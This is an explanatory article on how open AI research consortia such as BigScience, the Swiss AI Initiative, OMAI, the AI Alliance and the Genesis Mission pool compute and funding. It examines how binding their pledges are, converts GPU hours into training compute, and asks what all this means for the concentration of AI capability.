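# Pooled Compute and Funding in Open AI Research Consortia, and the Concentration of AI Capability

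## What open AI research consortia are and what concentration means

An open AI research consortium is a group of universities, companies, public bodies and foundations that pool computing time, money and staff to build AI models and tools for others to use. Most well-known consortia date from 2021 or later. By then, training a large language model (a program that learns to predict text and can therefore answer questions, translate and write code) took more specialised chips than a university normally owns. A few companies had enough chips, but most of them did not release their models.

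Founders of consortia often present their work as a way to counter the concentration of AI capability, meaning the degree to which few organisations hold the means to build, run or control the most capable AI. Whether pooling compute and funding can do this depends on how a model is made and which steps a consortium pays for. BigScience, an early project, kept unusually full records of both.

### BigScience and BLOOM

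BigScience grew out of conversations in early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and two men responsible for the French public supercomputer Jean Zay: Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the state body that owns it, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the computing centre that runs it. French academic and industrial researchers soon joined, according to BigScience's *Short history*, and in February the group applied for 5 million GPU hours, equivalent to about 570 AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs) running continuously for a year. In slides from that June, Tunstall (2021), of Hugging Face, dated the acceptance to 19 April and added the words "first half of the project". ITPro Today's *Meet BLOOM* valued the compute grant at $3 million.

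The organisers of BigScience were inspired by the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN that thousands of physicists share, and set the project up as a one-year research workshop that anyone in the field could join. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and several hundred of them contributed directly to something the project released (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). For the main training run, the workshop had sole use of 416 Nvidia A100 chips for 18 weeks, with 32 of them held back as spares. Training began in March 2022, lasted about three and a half months and took 1,082,990 GPU hours. It produced BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which works in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages.

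Accounts of the project's size differ. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from the French national research centre (CNRS), puts BLOOM's training at 5 million hours of processing, the figure in the grant application. The best count of actual use is in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), which reports 3.46 million GPU hours for everything BigScience ran, including 1.08 million for the final run. More than two thirds of the hours were therefore used for work other than training the finished model.

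### How a model is made and where the chips go

Much of that remainder was experimentation. A full-size training run costs too much to repeat, so developers settle the design beforehand by training small models that differ in a single respect and comparing their scores. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how BigScience did this. The team trained models, mostly with 1.3 billion parameters and typically on 112 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying the training text in some trials and the internal design in others. One trial compared methods of encoding word order. The model using the best method averaged 43.7 per cent across 27 test tasks, against 41.7 for a common alternative, and BLOOM adopted that method.

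Consortia also have to fund failed experiments and repeated runs, so a grant sized to the final run alone would leave them well short. BigScience tried out a 104-billion-parameter model on older V100 chips, and its training diverged beyond recovery. Luccioni and colleagues estimate that work on that model took 23 per cent of the electricity used by all the project's computations, compared with 37 per cent for the final BLOOM run. *Pythia* (2023), which documents a smaller project's suite of eight research models, reports 136,070 GPU hours for training each model once and 544,280 for the whole paper, because the team trained two versions of every model and then had to do both again. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) cites evidence that development runs can make up at least half of a model's total training footprint.

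Pretraining is that final run. The full-size model works through an enormous body of text, predicts each next token, and adjusts its parameters after each batch of predictions. Researchers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common approximation is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the total number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that BigScience took as a reference point, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. BigScience planned for about 3.9 × 10²³. GPU hours count how long someone reserved the chips, and FLOP count the arithmetic the model needed. The two are easy to confuse, and an hour on a new chip buys far more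 arithmetic than an hour on an old one: of BigScience's 3.46 million hours, 2.2 million were on the slower V100s.

Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions. BigScience trained BLOOM further on worked examples of tasks from 83 datasets and released the result as BLOOMZ. Developers now also use this stage for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Reinforcement learning can use a lot of chip time.

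Then someone has to run the model for its users, a step known as inference. Luccioni and colleagues monitored BLOOM running on 16 A100 chips for about 18 days, during which it handled 230,768 requests, or about 558 an hour. Around three quarters of the electricity went into keeping the model in memory. A service of that size would use 16 GPU-years every year, against roughly 124 for the final training run, so after eight years it would have used more chip time than the training did. Someone running the model only for themselves would need fewer chips, but still a lot by most laboratories' standards. According to Wolf, as reported by InfoQ (2022), it takes eight of the larger A100s or, for those willing to wait, an ordinary machine with 300 gigabytes of disk space.

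### What counts as open

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. An outside group can run and adapt a model with the weights alone, but it needs the data, code and methods to check what the model learned from or to rebuild it. *Champion for Openness*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several degrees of openness, from closed products such as GPT-4, through Meta's Llama 2, which required a special licence for very widely used applications, to releases that include the code to train the model from scratch.

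BLOOM is almost fully open. BigScience published the model's weights, code, training log and a catalogue of its data. However, the licence forbids certain harmful uses, so BLOOM does not meet the usual open-source standard, under which anyone may use the work for any purpose.

Whether a consortium is open in this sense depends on what it releases. Groups that call themselves consortia, or that the press groups under that name, do quite different things. Some build a model and publish it, and BigScience is a clear example. A model-building consortium counts as open if it releases at least the weights.

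Other bodies give researchers time on machines and let them choose their own projects. GENCI does this in France, where it processed 2,117 requests for a total of 140 million GPU hours in 2024. The National AI Research Resource pilot in the United States has a similar purpose. Whether a programme open to all applicants produces anything open depends on the conditions attached to its grants. The Swiss AI Initiative, a national programme led by the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, attaches some conditions. In its 2025 *Call for Large Grants*, it offers support for "open science artifacts" and asks applicants for a licensing plan. The wording still allows for results that are not open-sourced, since a funded project might have to clarify "how or if" it will open-source them.

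In the third arrangement, a product-access programme, a company gives researchers its own products, usually as compute credits (vouchers for its cloud service or AI models). This can be very useful to a laboratory with no budget, but it isn't open in the sense used here. Researchers can query a closed model but cannot inspect it, the company sets the terms, and access stops when the credits run out. Any openness comes from what the researchers later choose to publish.

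Real organisations mix these. The Swiss AI Initiative both trains its own models and awards machine time to others.

### The consortia of 2023

Three more groups formed within a few weeks of each other at the end of 2023, and their founders had different ideas about what to pool.

The Trillion Parameter Consortium came first. Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, announced it on 10 November with nearly sixty founding partners, including other national laboratories, universities, supercomputing centres in Europe, Japan and Australia, and chip and cloud companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. The name refers to models with a trillion parameters, a size that only the largest commercial systems were then approaching. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's announcement, *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative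 AI Models* (2023), training one such model would take months of dedicated time even on an exascale computer, which can perform a billion billion operations a second. The partners wanted such models for science, trained on research papers, scientific code and experimental data.

The partners agreed to share mostly knowledge. The announcement lists methods, tools and workflows, and voluntary coordination to avoid duplicating work. It does not commit any partner to a set amount of computing time. Martin (2024), in *ALCF Update*, slides from Argonne's computing facility, described the group as an "informal, virtual consortium", which seems right. It brings together institutions that already have supercomputers, and fits none of the three arrangements well.

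IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December with more than 50 other organisations. In Fortune, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (Weiss, 2023) presented it as a challenge to the dominant AI players. Maginative's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were absent. Members promised to "pool resources and knowledge" through working groups on safety tools, open models, software for AI hardware, and education, again without stating how much computing time they would contribute. *Champion for Openness* pointed out that they also left "open" undefined. Meta was itself one of the world's largest technology companies, which complicates the picture of challengers against incumbents.

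The Swiss AI Initiative started the same month with a pledge of over 10 million GPU hours and 20 million Swiss francs (Swiss AI Initiative, 2026). The GPU hours are on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. ETH Zurich, which belongs to the initiative, is also a founding member of the Trillion Parameter Consortium and the AI Alliance. Of the three groups, only the Swiss one began with a stated amount of chip time.

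### Three senses of concentration

People who say that AI is concentrated may mean that few organisations own the chips, that few can train a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), or that few decide who gets to use one. Analysts measure the three in different ways, and any one can change without the others.

Whoever owns chips controls what runs on them. BigScience owned no chips, and could use Jean Zay because a public body had bought the machine and chose to lend part of it to a single project for four months. The chips then went back to other users. Such public ownership puts computing power outside the large companies, although Jean Zay and Alps both depend on Nvidia chips.

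To train a frontier model, an organisation needs a great many chips in one place, for months without interruption, along with text and experienced engineers. A country may own plenty of chips but divide them among so many projects that none could train such a model. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues wrote that before BigScience only one non-corporate group outside China, EleutherAI, was developing large language models. As a result, they wrote, most models had been trained mainly on English text. Their deeper, political objection was that decisions made while building a widely used technology shape people's lives much as regulations do, but nobody consults the people affected.

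Once a model exists, whoever controls access to it has power over how others use it. BigScience's researchers faced this problem when comparing their small models with GPT-3. OpenAI let customers send text to the model and receive answers, but kept its details secret. Le Scao and colleagues therefore had to guess the sizes of the two versions they tested, and could not confirm that these were the models OpenAI had described in print. A company in that position can also change the model, raise the price or withdraw it. Some companies defend restricting access as a way to keep dangerous tools from people who would misuse them. Advocates of openness reply that outsiders can find and repair faults only in a model they can examine, and that restriction also benefits the company by removing competitors. Both arguments have some merit. BigScience itself worried enough about misuse to write prohibitions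 into BLOOM's licence, but it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

The different senses of concentration can diverge widely. When Meta released Llama 2, it gave up much of its power over who used the model but kept its chips and its ability to train the next one.

The Swiss call for proposals describes the problem as the "centralization of this key technology by a small set of private companies". The Swiss AI Initiative lists the risks as poor transparency and reliability, weak protection of intellectual property and personal data, and systems that don't reflect society's values. Most of these concerns are about who controls how AI is used. Publishing a model addresses them fairly directly, because Swiss hospitals, schools or firms can inspect it and run it on equipment of their choosing. However, a group that wants to train a successor still needs to obtain the chips.

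## What members promise and how binding it is

A consortium that owns no chips depends on what its members promise. They may offer cash or in-kind contributions such as time on a public supercomputer, hardware, compute credits or access to a company's models. Press releases often add several kinds together and give one figure in dollars, but a laboratory can't freely swap one kind for another. It can't pay salaries with compute credits, for example, and a team can plan a four-month training run much more easily around machines it controls than around credits.

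### Time on a public supercomputer

The Swiss AI Initiative's ten million GPU hours are a fairly pure example of a pledge of machine time. In March 2024, ETH Zurich and EPFL announced that the initiative would use the hours on the Alps supercomputer over the next 12 months (EPFL, *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, 2024). Alps's ten thousand chips would provide 87.6 million hours if they ran all year, so the universities promised the initiative about 11 per cent of the machine's annual capacity. They were less exact about the deadline, since the initiative's own website said this first phase would run until September 2024, only six months after the announcement.

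Since then the initiative has set its pledges year by year. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, it planned to hand out 10 to 20 million GPU hours through open calls for projects in 2025, and the same in 2026. That wide range leaves the universities plenty of room. Researchers with a large grant have a year to use their hours, and those with a small one have six months. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because unused machine time cannot be stored for later.

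Swiss public money pays for Alps, which belongs to CSCS, ETH Zurich's supercomputing centre. Other scientists cannot use the chips while they are in use for this work. Neither university put a price on the hours in the announcement, and any price would have been debatable. ITPro Today's $3 million valuation of the BigScience grant works out at 60 cents an hour, if it covered all 5 million hours that the group had applied for. The Swiss hours would be worth $6 million at that rate and $30 million at $3 an hour.

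The Swiss promise is fairly solid because the people providing the compute are nearly the same as the people using it. ETH Zurich owns the machine and co-leads the initiative. It has the same voting power as EPFL on the committee that decides on resources, where a member of CSCS sits as an observer. The universities could still cut the allocation if something more urgent came up, and it is hard to see who would hold them to their promise, but they would be taking resources from their own work.

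They hope to gain independence. Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, said that science should take the lead in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". Swisscom, the national telecoms company, had a more commercial reason to welcome the project. Its chief technology officer, Gerd Niehage, described such AI systems as a key part of digital products that its customers can trust.

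### Cash

Cash covers the people, data and equipment that a grant of GPU hours does not. The ETH Board, which oversees ETH Zurich, EPFL and other federal institutions, allocated 20 million francs to the Swiss AI Initiative for 2025 to 2028, or 5 million a year. The two universities and third parties will also contribute, according to the Board's announcement, *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, but it gives no amounts.

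EPFL mentions 20 million francs twice on its page about the initiative, once as the investment behind a new Swiss National AI Institute and once as further backing for the initiative itself. The two figures probably refer to the same money and should not be added together, since the ETH Board described a single allocation and the institute now runs the initiative. The sum is modest for the more than 800 researchers EPFL counts. It comes to 5 million francs a year, or about 6,000 francs per researcher, so most of their pay must come from elsewhere.

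A comparable case in the United States is OMAI (Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science). The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, leads the project, working with four universities to build fully open models for scientists. ("Multimodal" models handle images or video as well as text.) According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), Ai2 won $152 million for the project in 2025, with $77 million from Nvidia and $75 million from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research.

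The NSF provides its share under a cooperative agreement, a type of federal award in which the agency stays involved in the work. The recipient must follow a budget and report on its progress. This commitment is much firmer than a press release, but it has conditions. Congress normally funds the agency one year at a time, and federal rules may let the agency end an award that no longer fits its priorities.

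The NSF does not expect a commercial return. Wendy Nilsen, a senior NSF official, described the aim as providing shared resources that scientists in many fields can use to build, test and reproduce AI systems.

### Donated hardware

At least part of Nvidia's contribution to OMAI is hardware. Writing for the company in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*, Wells said it would provide HGX B300 systems, which contain its Blackwell Ultra chips, and a software platform. Cirrascale, a cloud company, manages the equipment for Ai2.

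It is unclear whether Nvidia's $77 million is cash or the value of donated hardware. Nextgov's *NVIDIA, NSF join forces with nonprofit to bring AI to scientific research* (2025) treated it as separate from the hardware and software, which would make it cash on top of the machines. Ai2 called it an investment from Nvidia. Wells referred to new hardware "funded by the support", which suggests that the money buys the machines. If so, Nvidia could have valued them at the price a customer would pay, which is more than they cost to make. The recipient may not mind, since it would otherwise have had to pay that price. But the contribution would then cost Nvidia less than $77 million, whereas the NSF's $75 million costs taxpayers the full amount.

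Hardware has no expiry date, though it ages and someone has to keep paying for power and maintenance. It gives the laboratory machines it can plan around, which matters because much of the work is trial and error. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work has accounted for 82 per cent of the effort in some training projects. A team with its own cluster can rerun a failed experiment the same evening, whereas a team with a fixed balance of credits first has to consider whether it has enough left.

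Nvidia, the donor, also benefits. It gets a public demonstration of its newest systems, and scientists who learn on them will probably write code that suits its chips.

### Compute credits and access to models

A compute credit is a balance that a supplier puts on a researcher's account. The supplier deducts from it at its own prices whenever the researcher rents a chip or sends a request to a model. A million dollars of credit buys 500,000 GPU hours at $2 an hour but only 250,000 at $4. The recipient of a pledge in credits therefore bears the risk that prices rise, and gains if they fall, whereas a pledge in hours leaves the risk of higher prices with the giver.

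The cost to the supplier depends on how busy its machines are. Lending a chip that would otherwise stand idle costs little more than the electricity. If a paying customer wants the same chip, lending it means giving up a sale, so the supplier has a reason to serve the customer first. Credits also often expire, and the supplier keeps whatever the researchers haven't spent, so they may use less than the amount announced in the original press release.

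Access to models is narrower. The company waives or reduces the fee for using its models through an API, an interface that other programs can call. Sometimes it also lets researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), but it doesn't give them the weights.

OpenAI's NextGenAI combines several of these forms. In March 2025, OpenAI committed $50 million in research grants, compute funding and API access to 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT, Oxford and the Boston Public Library (*Introducing NextGenAI*, 2025). The company did not say how much of the total was money, what prices it used to value the rest, or when the offer would end. An equal split would give each institution about $3.3 million. OpenAI calls the programme a consortium, but it is the only member the announcement describes as contributing anything.

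Some of this support could lead to open models. MIT's students and staff were to use API access and compute funding to train and fine-tune their own models. At Oxford, the Bodleian Library was using the API to transcribe rare texts, which may be a great help to historians but does little for anyone who wants to build a model. OpenAI presented NextGenAI as a complement to ChatGPT Edu, the version of its chatbot for universities, so people who learn to use its tools on a grant are also potential customers.

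### The Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion

The Genesis Mission, a US government programme for using AI in science, has attracted much larger pledges. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and it began at the Department of Energy, which has 17 national laboratories. In December the department signed memorandums of understanding with a first group of partners, announced in *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. A consortium followed in February 2026. Its members join working groups, attend events and offer support, and the department chose an intermediary, TechWerx, to administer it.

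On 22 July the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced that the consortium had received more than $800 million in commitments. By then it had 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies as members, besides the national laboratories. Their commitments included computing resources and credits, access to models, cloud services, research partnerships, direct funding and "scientific expertise". The department did not break down the total, so it is impossible to tell how much of it was expertise or who set the value of the experts' time.

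The $2.4 billion figure comes from a White House fact sheet, *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026), which accompanied a summit in Washington on 8 October. The sum covers computing resources and technology support from 11 companies for more than 15 federal agencies, according to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. Constantin's *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (2026) attributed the entire $2.4 billion to those five companies, but their pledges total $2 billion. The remaining $400 million must come from the other six, which include Amazon Web Services and the memory-chip maker Micron.

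It isn't clear whether the October figure includes the July commitments. If it does, the new pledges come to at most $1.6 billion. If it doesn't, the combined total is more than $3.2 billion. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) put federal commitments at over $5 billion in July, so in either case the government has promised more than the companies.

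Nvidia's $1 billion commitment makes up more than 40 per cent of the October total. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, reported that Nvidia had set that value itself and would spread the commitment over five years, or about $200 million a year if spread evenly. The company named three uses: university research, quantum computing in the US, and support for cloud providers that serve government needs. It did not say how much each would get. Only some of this is likely to reach scientists as chip time. Cloud providers also buy a lot of Nvidia's chips, so money that supports them could return to Nvidia as orders.

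The other pledges raise a more practical problem, because a biologist with a large balance of credits could still end up waiting for chips. "Credits are not capacity," Constantin wrote, because the companies that issue them sell the same machine time to commercial customers. Citing Bloomberg, she added that it was unclear how anyone would set the promised computing power aside for scientists.

In July, IBM promised to provide "up to" $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years, GovConWire reported. That wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so IBM could keep its promise and still deliver far less, for example if few researchers asked for time.

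The same companies can receive public money from the programme. IBM will lead one of the Department of Energy's projects, and Nvidia is a collaborator on several others. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, found that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits in the first 278 team awards. The department had required large teams to include a private partner when it invited applications for $293 million in funding. That rule by itself would bring in many companies, so the count doesn't show that pledges won anyone an award. Still, a donor to the consortium may also be working on a publicly funded project, and a full account of its contribution would have to subtract the public money it receives.

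Other announcements at the October summit also mixed public and private promises. IANS described a $1 billion plan for scientific computing and training that involves universities, industry and the state of Georgia. More than 14 universities in ten states will take part in a regional computing consortium, and five universities in North and South Carolina are to set up their own hub. A separate X-Labs Consortium, for interdisciplinary research teams, expects over $310 million from companies and philanthropists.

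### From a target to a used hour

The sums are hard to compare, so it helps to ask how far each pledge has progressed. The least binding stage is a target, which is the amount an organisation hopes to raise. Next is a letter of intent, in which a named party says it expects to contribute but usually keeps the right to withdraw. A contract, or a formal award from a public funder, establishes who owes what and by when. After that, someone has to install a machine that researchers can log into, and the researchers have to run something on it.

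Press announcements fall between a letter of intent and a contract. A company that has publicly named a sum would be embarrassed to withdraw it, which may be a strong motive to pay if the company wants the government's goodwill. But outsiders cannot tell from an announcement whether the company has signed an agreement. American courts generally do not enforce a bare promise to make a gift, though they may if the recipient reasonably relied on it, for example by hiring staff. Some states enforce pledges to charities more readily. Memorandums of understanding often state that they create no legal duties.

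| Pledge | Form | Period | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance campaign: $100 million and 10,000 GPU-years | Funding and in-kind infrastructure | 2026 campaign | Target |
| AI Alliance's Project Tapestry | Models, data and computing from partners | Not stated | Letters of intent |
| Genesis Mission partners, December 2025 | Collaboration with 24 organisations | Not stated | Memorandums of understanding |
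| Genesis Mission Consortium, October 2026: $2.4 billion | Mainly tools and credits | Five years for Nvidia's share | Public announcement |
| NextGenAI: $50 million | Grants, compute funding and API access | Not stated | Public announcement, with some early use |
| Swiss AI Initiative: 20 million francs | Cash | 2025 to 2028 | Formal allocation |
| OMAI, NSF share: $75 million | Cash | Not stated | Formal award |
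| OMAI, Nvidia share: $77 million | Hardware and software, perhaps also cash | Not stated | Installed machines |
| Swiss AI Initiative: 10 million GPU hours | Public machine time | First meant for 12 months | Installed machine, in use |
| BigScience: 5 million GPU hours requested | Public machine time | One-year project | 3.46 million hours used |

The AI Alliance's figures are large compared with the others, but the Alliance labels them as targets and does not list how much anyone has given towards them. The group, which now has more than 200 member organisations, wants over $100 million for open data, models and agents, plus 10,000 GPU-years of infrastructure. That much chip time would be roughly equivalent to the whole of Alps for a year, or nearly nine times the original Swiss pledge.

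The Alliance's Project Tapestry has got slightly further. It is meant to bring together researchers, model developers, data providers and owners of computing infrastructure, and partners join through a letter of intent. The Alliance's new trade association is a more dependable source of income, since its members pay dues, which fund policy work, advocacy and industry programmes. For now, paying members have a clearer obligation to fund advocacy for open AI than to supply chips for it.

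A single project's funding and compute can also be at different stages. Ai2 had a formal award for OMAI in 2025 but no new machines until 2026, so it had to do its early work on other computers. The Swiss AI Initiative received its GPU hours in December 2023, but the ETH Board's money only covers the years from 2025, so its members had to pay their engineers from existing budgets until then.

### What has arrived so far

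OMAI shows that a pledge can turn into working machines fairly quickly. Nextgov covered the award in August 2025, and about nine months later, on 7 May 2026, Ai2 announced that the Nvidia systems were coming into operation. Ai2 did not give the number of chips, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the cluster is what $77 million should buy.

On the same day, Ai2 listed several results from the project, including Molmo 2, a model that interprets video, and Olmo Hybrid, a language model that in some cases learned about twice as efficiently from its training data as earlier ones. These models are products of the award, but most of the computing for them must have happened elsewhere because the new cluster was just starting up.

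The Swiss pledges have broadly been kept. After the first ten million hours, the initiative offered more for 2025 and 2026, and in August 2026 it opened a fourth call for large grants. It probably wouldn't have done so if Alps had failed to deliver. The universities had also promised a national language model and spoken of building models with more than 50 billion parameters. In September 2025 they released Apertus, which has 70 billion. The later offers don't show whether researchers used the original ten million hours within the intended year, so that is harder to confirm.

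BigScience used 3.46 million computing hours, about 70 per cent of what it had applied for. The group may have overestimated its needs, or GENCI may have approved less than it requested, so the gap does not necessarily mean that the French authorities failed to deliver what they had promised.

Pledges can also fall far short without anyone openly breaking them. When OpenAI started as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, its backers announced commitments of $1 billion. In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised its money there instead, which gave the original backers less reason to pay. Even so, a laboratory that had ordered chips expecting the full $1 billion would have been in serious trouble.

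Two months after the summit, it is too early to judge the October pledges to Genesis. In early December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* relayed Nvidia's statement that the programme had started hundreds of projects in its first year, from more than 5,000 proposals. So the government is choosing projects, and there is no lack of demand. But the number of projects does not show how many of the companies' credits scientists have received or spent. To show that, the Department of Energy would have to publish how many credits each company issued, how many researchers used, and how many expired.

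## How much training a pledge buys

Pledges come in GPU hours, GPU-years and dollars, and none of these units shows what kind of model a consortium could train. Converting them all into FLOP lets us compare them with the compute used in a training run. Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's language model, is the best case for working out the conversion rate because its developers published both their compute calculation and the GPU hours used.

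### From GPU hours to a trained model

A block of machine time delivers this much arithmetic:

FLOP = GPU hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation.

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait, and utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data from storage or for results from the thousands of other chips working on the same model.

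Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens floating-point operations (FLOP). Apertus 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is 7 per cent more. The formula ignores attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it, and that probably explains most of the difference.

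The main run took about 6 million GPU hours on the GH200 chips of the Alps supercomputer. That works out to roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour, or 312 trillion operations a second. The chip's nominal peak is 989 trillion, so utilisation was about 32 per cent, which is normal for this kind of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 per cent when they estimated what two Chinese companies had spent on pretraining. The chips on Alps cannot reach their nominal peak because each one is limited to 660 watts (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*), so the 32 per cent understates how well the software used them.

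A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. For the H800, a closely related Nvidia chip, Denain and Wu use 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,513 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A team that manages to train at the lower precision can get up to about 50% more computation from the same pledge.

The figure of 6 million hours is too low to use for planning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call it an underestimate because it leaves out time spent loading the model, early performance problems, failures and downtime. The run processed 723 tokens per second on each of its 4,096 chips. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million hours, so the reported figure is close to what the run would have needed if nothing had gone wrong.

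A fault in the chips' driver software slowed some processors unpredictably, another in the operating system crashed whole nodes (groups of four chips), and the original storage was too slow. Because the team expected a failure every few hours, it saved the model's state every 250 training steps, so that a crash would erase only the work done since the last save. Large runs also lose some time to coordination, even without faults. When the team spread the same work over 4,096 chips instead of 32, each chip worked at 80 per cent of its former pace.

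Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that, with a production set-up in place, a team could realistically train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million GPU hours, nearly 50% more than the reported figure. At this pace, each GPU hour yields only about 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is the safer rate for deciding how much machine time to request.

The formula for training FLOP also becomes less accurate when a model learns to handle long documents, because attention then accounts for much more of the computation. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, the formula gives 48 billion operations per token. In the stage that trained it to read 262,144 tokens at once, each chip performed 181 trillion operations and processed 712 tokens per second, or about 254 billion operations per token. Such stages are usually short, and this one covered only 60 billion of about 4 trillion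 tokens, so it barely affected the total.

### What the main pledges would buy

Converting a dollar pledge into training also requires a price per GPU hour. Denain and Wu used $1.50 to $3.00, a range meant for spending in 2024 and 2025 on chips about as fast as those in Alps. At those prices, Apertus 70B's final run would have cost $13 million to $27 million with the planned overheads. Prices in late 2026 may differ, but the range is wide enough for a rough conversion.

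| Pledge | GPU hours | FLOP at Apertus's reported rate | Final runs like Apertus 70B, with overheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large grant of 1 million hours | 1 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.1 |
| First Swiss pledge | 10 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| Upper end of the Swiss offer for 2025 or 2026 | 20 million | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |
| AI Alliance target of 10,000 GPU-years | 87.6 million | 1 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
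| NextGenAI's $50 million, if all of it bought chip time | 17 to 33 million | 1.9 to 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 to 4 |
| Genesis Mission's $2.4 billion, if all of it bought chip time | 0.8 to 1.6 billion | 0.9 to 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 90 to 180 |

Ten million hours would therefore be enough for one final run like that of Apertus 70B, with a little to spare. At the reported rate, a consortium could instead train a 125-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model on 27 trillion, or about fifteen 8-billion-parameter models on 15 trillion each. A group that mainly wants models for hospitals or schools to run on their own equipment might well prefer the small ones, which are much cheaper to operate.

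One million hours would be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch on that much text, but not a 70-billion-parameter one. BLOOM's final run in 2022 also took roughly one million hours, on older A100 chips that each delivered about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per hour. The same run would need about 350,000 hours on Alps. Pledges of the same number of hours can therefore differ threefold in the computation they provide, depending on the year and the machine.

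At Apertus's reported rate, the AI Alliance's target of 10,000 GPU-years would be just about enough to train a far more ambitious model, with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The Trillion Parameter Consortium is named for models of that size. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those, so a model with a trillion parameters in total could need much less compute. The chips would also have to work together. A single large run would be much harder to carry out on a few hundred chips at each of thirty sites than on ten thousand chips in one building.

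The dollar figures in the table are upper limits on how much training each pledge could buy. Wilkinson reported that the $2.4 billion covers AI tools as well as credits, and a subscription to an existing model can't be used to train a new one. Most of the projects that will share the money do not plan to train a large language model. Large customers also usually negotiate discounts on list prices, so a million dollars of credit may buy less than a million dollars of cash. The limits could rise if chip time becomes cheaper before researchers spend the credits. Even so, the last row does not describe a public project with the means to train 90 models like Apertus.

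OpenAI's $50 million for NextGenAI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only part of it is chip time, though the full amount would match or exceed the original Swiss pledge if spent that way. Split equally, the money comes to $3.3 million per institution, which would buy at most 2.2 million chip-hours.

### Hours outside the final run

The conversions in the table also assume that every hour goes into a final training run, which no project achieves. BigScience used only 31 per cent of its hours to train the final BLOOM model. Apertus 1.5, the 2026 successor to the first Swiss model, is a more recent comparison.

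The Apertus team continued pretraining its two existing models on a mixture of text, images and sound rather than starting again. The 8-billion-parameter model received about 4 trillion more tokens and the 70-billion-parameter one about 2 trillion. Xu and colleagues report about 225,000 logged GPU hours for the smaller model's main stages and 1.5 million for the larger one's. Training both models to handle long documents took about 320,000 more, bringing the total to about 2 million. The project's allocation over its whole duration, however, was 9 million hours.

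The 9 million hours cover the whole project, while the 2 million are only those the team logged for the production stages of pretraining. The remaining 7 million went on some unlogged stages, all the post-training, the evaluation and the small trial runs. Xu and colleagues do not break these hours down, so readers cannot tell whether most of them went on experiments or on post-training.

The project's 9 million chip-hours probably exclude idle time and related work by other Swiss AI projects. At the assumed 560 watts per chip, they come to about 5 gigawatt hours, which matches the energy estimate for the whole project, and that estimate excludes both. If the 9 million hours do too, the reservation on Alps was larger than 9 million hours.

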